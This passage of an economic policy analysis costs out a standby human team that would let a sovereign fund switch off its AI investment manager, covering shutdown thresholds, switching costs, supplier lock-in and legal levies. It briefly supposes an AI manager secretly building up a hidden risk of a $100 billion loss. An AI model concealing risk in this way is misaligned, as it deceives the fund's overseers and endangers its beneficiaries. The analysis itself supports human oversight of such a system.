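The calculation so far assumes that a shutdown is outside the owner's control, as when a government orders a supplier to switch off its models, but the owner will often have to make the decision. It should stop the AI manager when the expected harm of keeping it, H, exceeds the cost of switching, X. In the example, X is $20 billion without a standby team and about $1.7 billion with one.

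Suppose the ministry suspects that the AI manager is building up a hidden risk that could lose the fund $100 billion. It should act once it puts the chance of that loss above 1.7 percent if it has a team, or above 20 percent if it doesn't. An unexplained discrepancy found by an auditor might justify an estimate of 2 percent, but evidence strong enough to justify 20 percent might come only after much of the damage.

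| Expected harm of keeping the AI manager | Without a team | With a team | Gain from having the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Keep it, lose $1 billion | Keep it, lose $1 billion | None |
| $5 billion | Keep it, lose $5 billion | Switch, lose $1.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $15 billion | Keep it, lose $15 billion | Switch, lose $1.7 billion | $13.3 billion |
| $50 billion | Switch, lose $20 billion | Switch, lose $1.7 billion | $18.3 billion |

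If a warning with an expected harm of $8 billion came once every ten years, the team would save $6.3 billion each time, or an average of $630 million a year. That is four times the cost of the team, its systems and its drills. It would also cover the cost of having people run up to 4 or 5 percent of the fund, if running that share was what kept the takeover down to a month.

This benefit is easy to overlook. An owner without a team would never have acted on such warnings, so it would have no shutdowns in its history, and an official who estimated p from that history would conclude that a team was unnecessary.

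A lower threshold also leads to more mistaken shutdowns, each costing $1.7 billion plus the trading costs of any handover that follows. If the ministry stopped a harmless AI manager once for every time it stopped a harmful one, the saving per decade would fall from $6.3 billion to $4.6 billion. A nervous minister could reduce the saving further, so the owner needs people who can judge a warning as well as people who can act on it.

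A higher switching cost also lets the AI manager's supplier charge more. Over a five-year contract, a supplier that knew leaving would cost the fund $20 billion could in theory overcharge by up to $4 billion a year. With a standby team, the limit would be about $330 million a year. Competition and the fear of losing other clients should keep any overcharge well below either limit. But a team that prevented a fee rise of one basis point would save $200 million a year, more than the $150 million it cost, even if the AI manager never stopped. In an ordinary fee dispute, a rival AI supplier might keep fees down just as well for less money.

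### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows how likely a shutdown must be for the spending to break even. The only benefit included is a faster takeover.

| Change | Team, systems and drills | The same plus a 10% human-run share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Salaries double | 1.1% | 6.6% |
| Disruption costs 3% of the fund a year | 0.3% | 2.1% |
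| Disruption costs 0.1% of the fund a year | 8.2% | 63% |
| Takeover without a team lasts 3 months | 4.5% | 35% |
| AI manager's advantage is 0.1 points | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| AI manager's advantage is 3 points | 1.9% | 35% |

The salary bill is one of the least important numbers in the calculation, so an owner that hires cheaper people or cuts the team from 150 to 100 hardly changes the result.

The value of a standby team depends most on the cost of disruption, which the owner can change. A fund with no derivatives, enough cash for a year's payments and a portfolio that people can hold safely might lose only 0.1 percent in a year of disruption, so it would need a much smaller team. The case for a large team is strongest when the AI manager holds thousands of linked contracts.

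The value of a standing team also depends heavily on how long a takeover would take without one. An outside index manager with a signed contract and open accounts might take over in three months, which would remove most of the benefit of keeping a team. But that may not be possible if other funds call on the same manager in the same week.

Short outages don't count towards p. At 1 percent a year, a three-week interruption, as long as June 2026's, would cost the fund about $1.2 billion. A team that needed a month to gain full control would avoid only part of that loss, mainly by paying margin and keeping hedges in place.

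The owner can't learn p from its own experience either. Even if a fund's AI manager ran for 20 years without a shutdown, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 14 percent, because at that rate about one fund in 20 would go 20 years without a shutdown. Officials will have to estimate p from the possible causes of a shutdown, such as court orders, supplier bankruptcies and loss of trust.

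There is a good reason to spend more than the break-even rule suggests. A government order that stopped every AI supplier would probably come in a bad year for markets and tax revenue, when the state could least afford a further loss. People buy fire insurance for a similar reason, although on average they pay more in premiums than they get back.

Disruption at a fund that owned most of its country's economy would also cause losses for others. If the fund held 60 percent of every company and disruption cost those companies 1 percent of their value, other shareholders would lose about $13 billion on top of the fund's $20 billion loss. Workers and customers would lose too, and the fund's accounts would not show any of these losses to others.

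### When the AI manager becomes much better

The cost of the human-run share rises in proportion to the AI manager's advantage. If the AI manager earned 3 points a year more than people could, a 10 percent share would cost $6 billion a year and a 1 percent share $600 million. The ministry would be under heavy pressure to shrink the human-run share.

A large advantage for the AI manager also weakens the owner's position in a way that no team of people can fix. After a shutdown, the fund loses the AI manager's extra return until it finds an equally good replacement. If that takes a year, the fund loses a year of extra return.

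| AI manager's advantage | Cost of switching without a team | Cost of switching with a team |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $22 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 0.5 points | $30 billion | $11.7 billion |
| 3 points | $80 billion | $61.7 billion |

The team saves $18.3 billion in every row. With a small advantage, that saving cuts the cost of switching by more than four-fifths and makes the owner much freer to act. With an advantage of 3 points, it cuts the cost by less than a quarter, and the ministry would still tolerate an expected harm of more than $60 billion.

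A second AI from another supplier could shorten the year without an AI manager, unless the owner had come to distrust both. A 3-point advantage from the AI manager would bring in an extra $60 billion a year, as much as the fund already pays out. If the state added all of it to its regular payments, stopping the AI manager would halve them. The state could avoid this by saving the extra money or spending it on one-off projects.

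### Why the budget would shrink

If the yearly chance of a shutdown is 0.82 percent, the team is just worth its cost, but there is an 85 percent chance that it won't be needed for 20 years. A minister who abolishes the team at the start of a four-year term saves $600 million and has a 97 percent chance of leaving office before a shutdown happens.

Standby staff also make a fund look less efficient on common measures. Wealth Professional reports that assets per employee at the CPP fund rose from C$269 million to C$364 million over four years, and treats this as an improvement. Adding 150 standby staff to the 678 employees of Norway's fund would lower its assets per employee by 18 percent.

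A fund's staff can shrink while its assets grow. The Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board's *FY2026 2028 Budget Proposal* (2025) shows authorised staff at the Thrift Savings Plan's agency falling from 324 in 2020 to 267 in 2025, a period in which the plan's assets rose strongly. The agency's new record-keeping contract may explain part of the drop, so this isn't evidence that it cut a reserve of staff.

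A standby team looks even worse when compared with AI, because it could not report similar gains. Nicolai Tangen told Reuters in March 2026 that Norway's fund had invested millions of kroner in AI and gained billions, though he gave no exact figures or period. He also advised other chief executives against setting targets for job cuts, because such targets create resistance. A standby team could shrink even without a target if nobody filled its vacancies.

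Ordinary risk limits wouldn't protect it either. Norges Bank's board wants less than a 20 percent chance that operational gains and losses will reach 1 billion kroner in a year. A shutdown with a 0.82 percent chance would barely affect that figure, even though it might cost 180 billion kroner. An owner worried about rare disasters needs a separate limit, such as a maximum expected loss from a shutdown on any given day.

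### How a law could protect the money

Norway's finance ministry limits how much of its fund's management costs it will reimburse. In 2025 the limit was 8.1 billion kroner, and the costs that counted towards it came to 6.6 billion. The unused 1.5 billion kroner is about $150 million, the assumed cost of the standby team, its systems and its drills. The fund could therefore have paid for the team within the limit, but the limit would not have ensured that the team was kept the next year.

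A fixed levy would set aside a percentage of the fund for standing capacity before anyone discussed other spending. At 0.75 basis points, it would raise $150 million from a $2 trillion fund and grow with the fund. A levy on the fund's current value would drop to $129 million if shares lost 20 percent, so the levy should be based on the fund's average value over 12 quarters, as the payout rule is.

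Thrift Savings Plan members pay something like a levy, because their accounts cover any expenses that the plan's offsets don't. That charge fell from 5.8 basis points in 2022 to 3.4 in 2025. Members benefited, but because the charge follows actual spending, it can't stop that spending from falling.

Money also doesn't guarantee capacity, since a fund could spend its whole levy on consultants or on subscriptions to the AI manager's own supplier. A legal minimum works better if it specifies how many staff must stay in practice and what they must be able to do, such as how quickly they can pay margin from the custodian's records. The law could then let the fund find the cheapest way to meet it.

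If the law requires a minimum of 42 people, the fund will tend to treat that as a target and keep only 42. Minimums also go out of date, and a requirement written for today's markets could force the fund to train people in tasks that no longer exist. The state audit office could review the requirements every five years and publish its advice, so that parliament changes them for stated reasons and not during a budget dispute.

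Exempting standby costs from the ordinary cost limit would also help. Norway reimburses performance fees to outside managers on top of its limit, so a good year for those managers doesn't leave less money for the rest of the budget. Standby costs could get the same treatment, provided any unspent money goes back to the fund. The fund's managers would then gain nothing by cutting the standby team to pay for something else.

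The owner should also approve money for the takeover itself in advance. The Thrift Savings Plan's gross expenses rose from $401 million in 2021 to $502 million in 2022, the year it moved its members' accounts to a new system. If the move caused the whole rise, it cost about 1.4 basis points of the plan's assets. The same share of a $2 trillion fund would be roughly $270 million. A law could let the fund spend that much as soon as the minister signs a shutdown order. Otherwise the team taking over might have to wait for a vote in parliament before it could pay an outside manager or bring back former staff.
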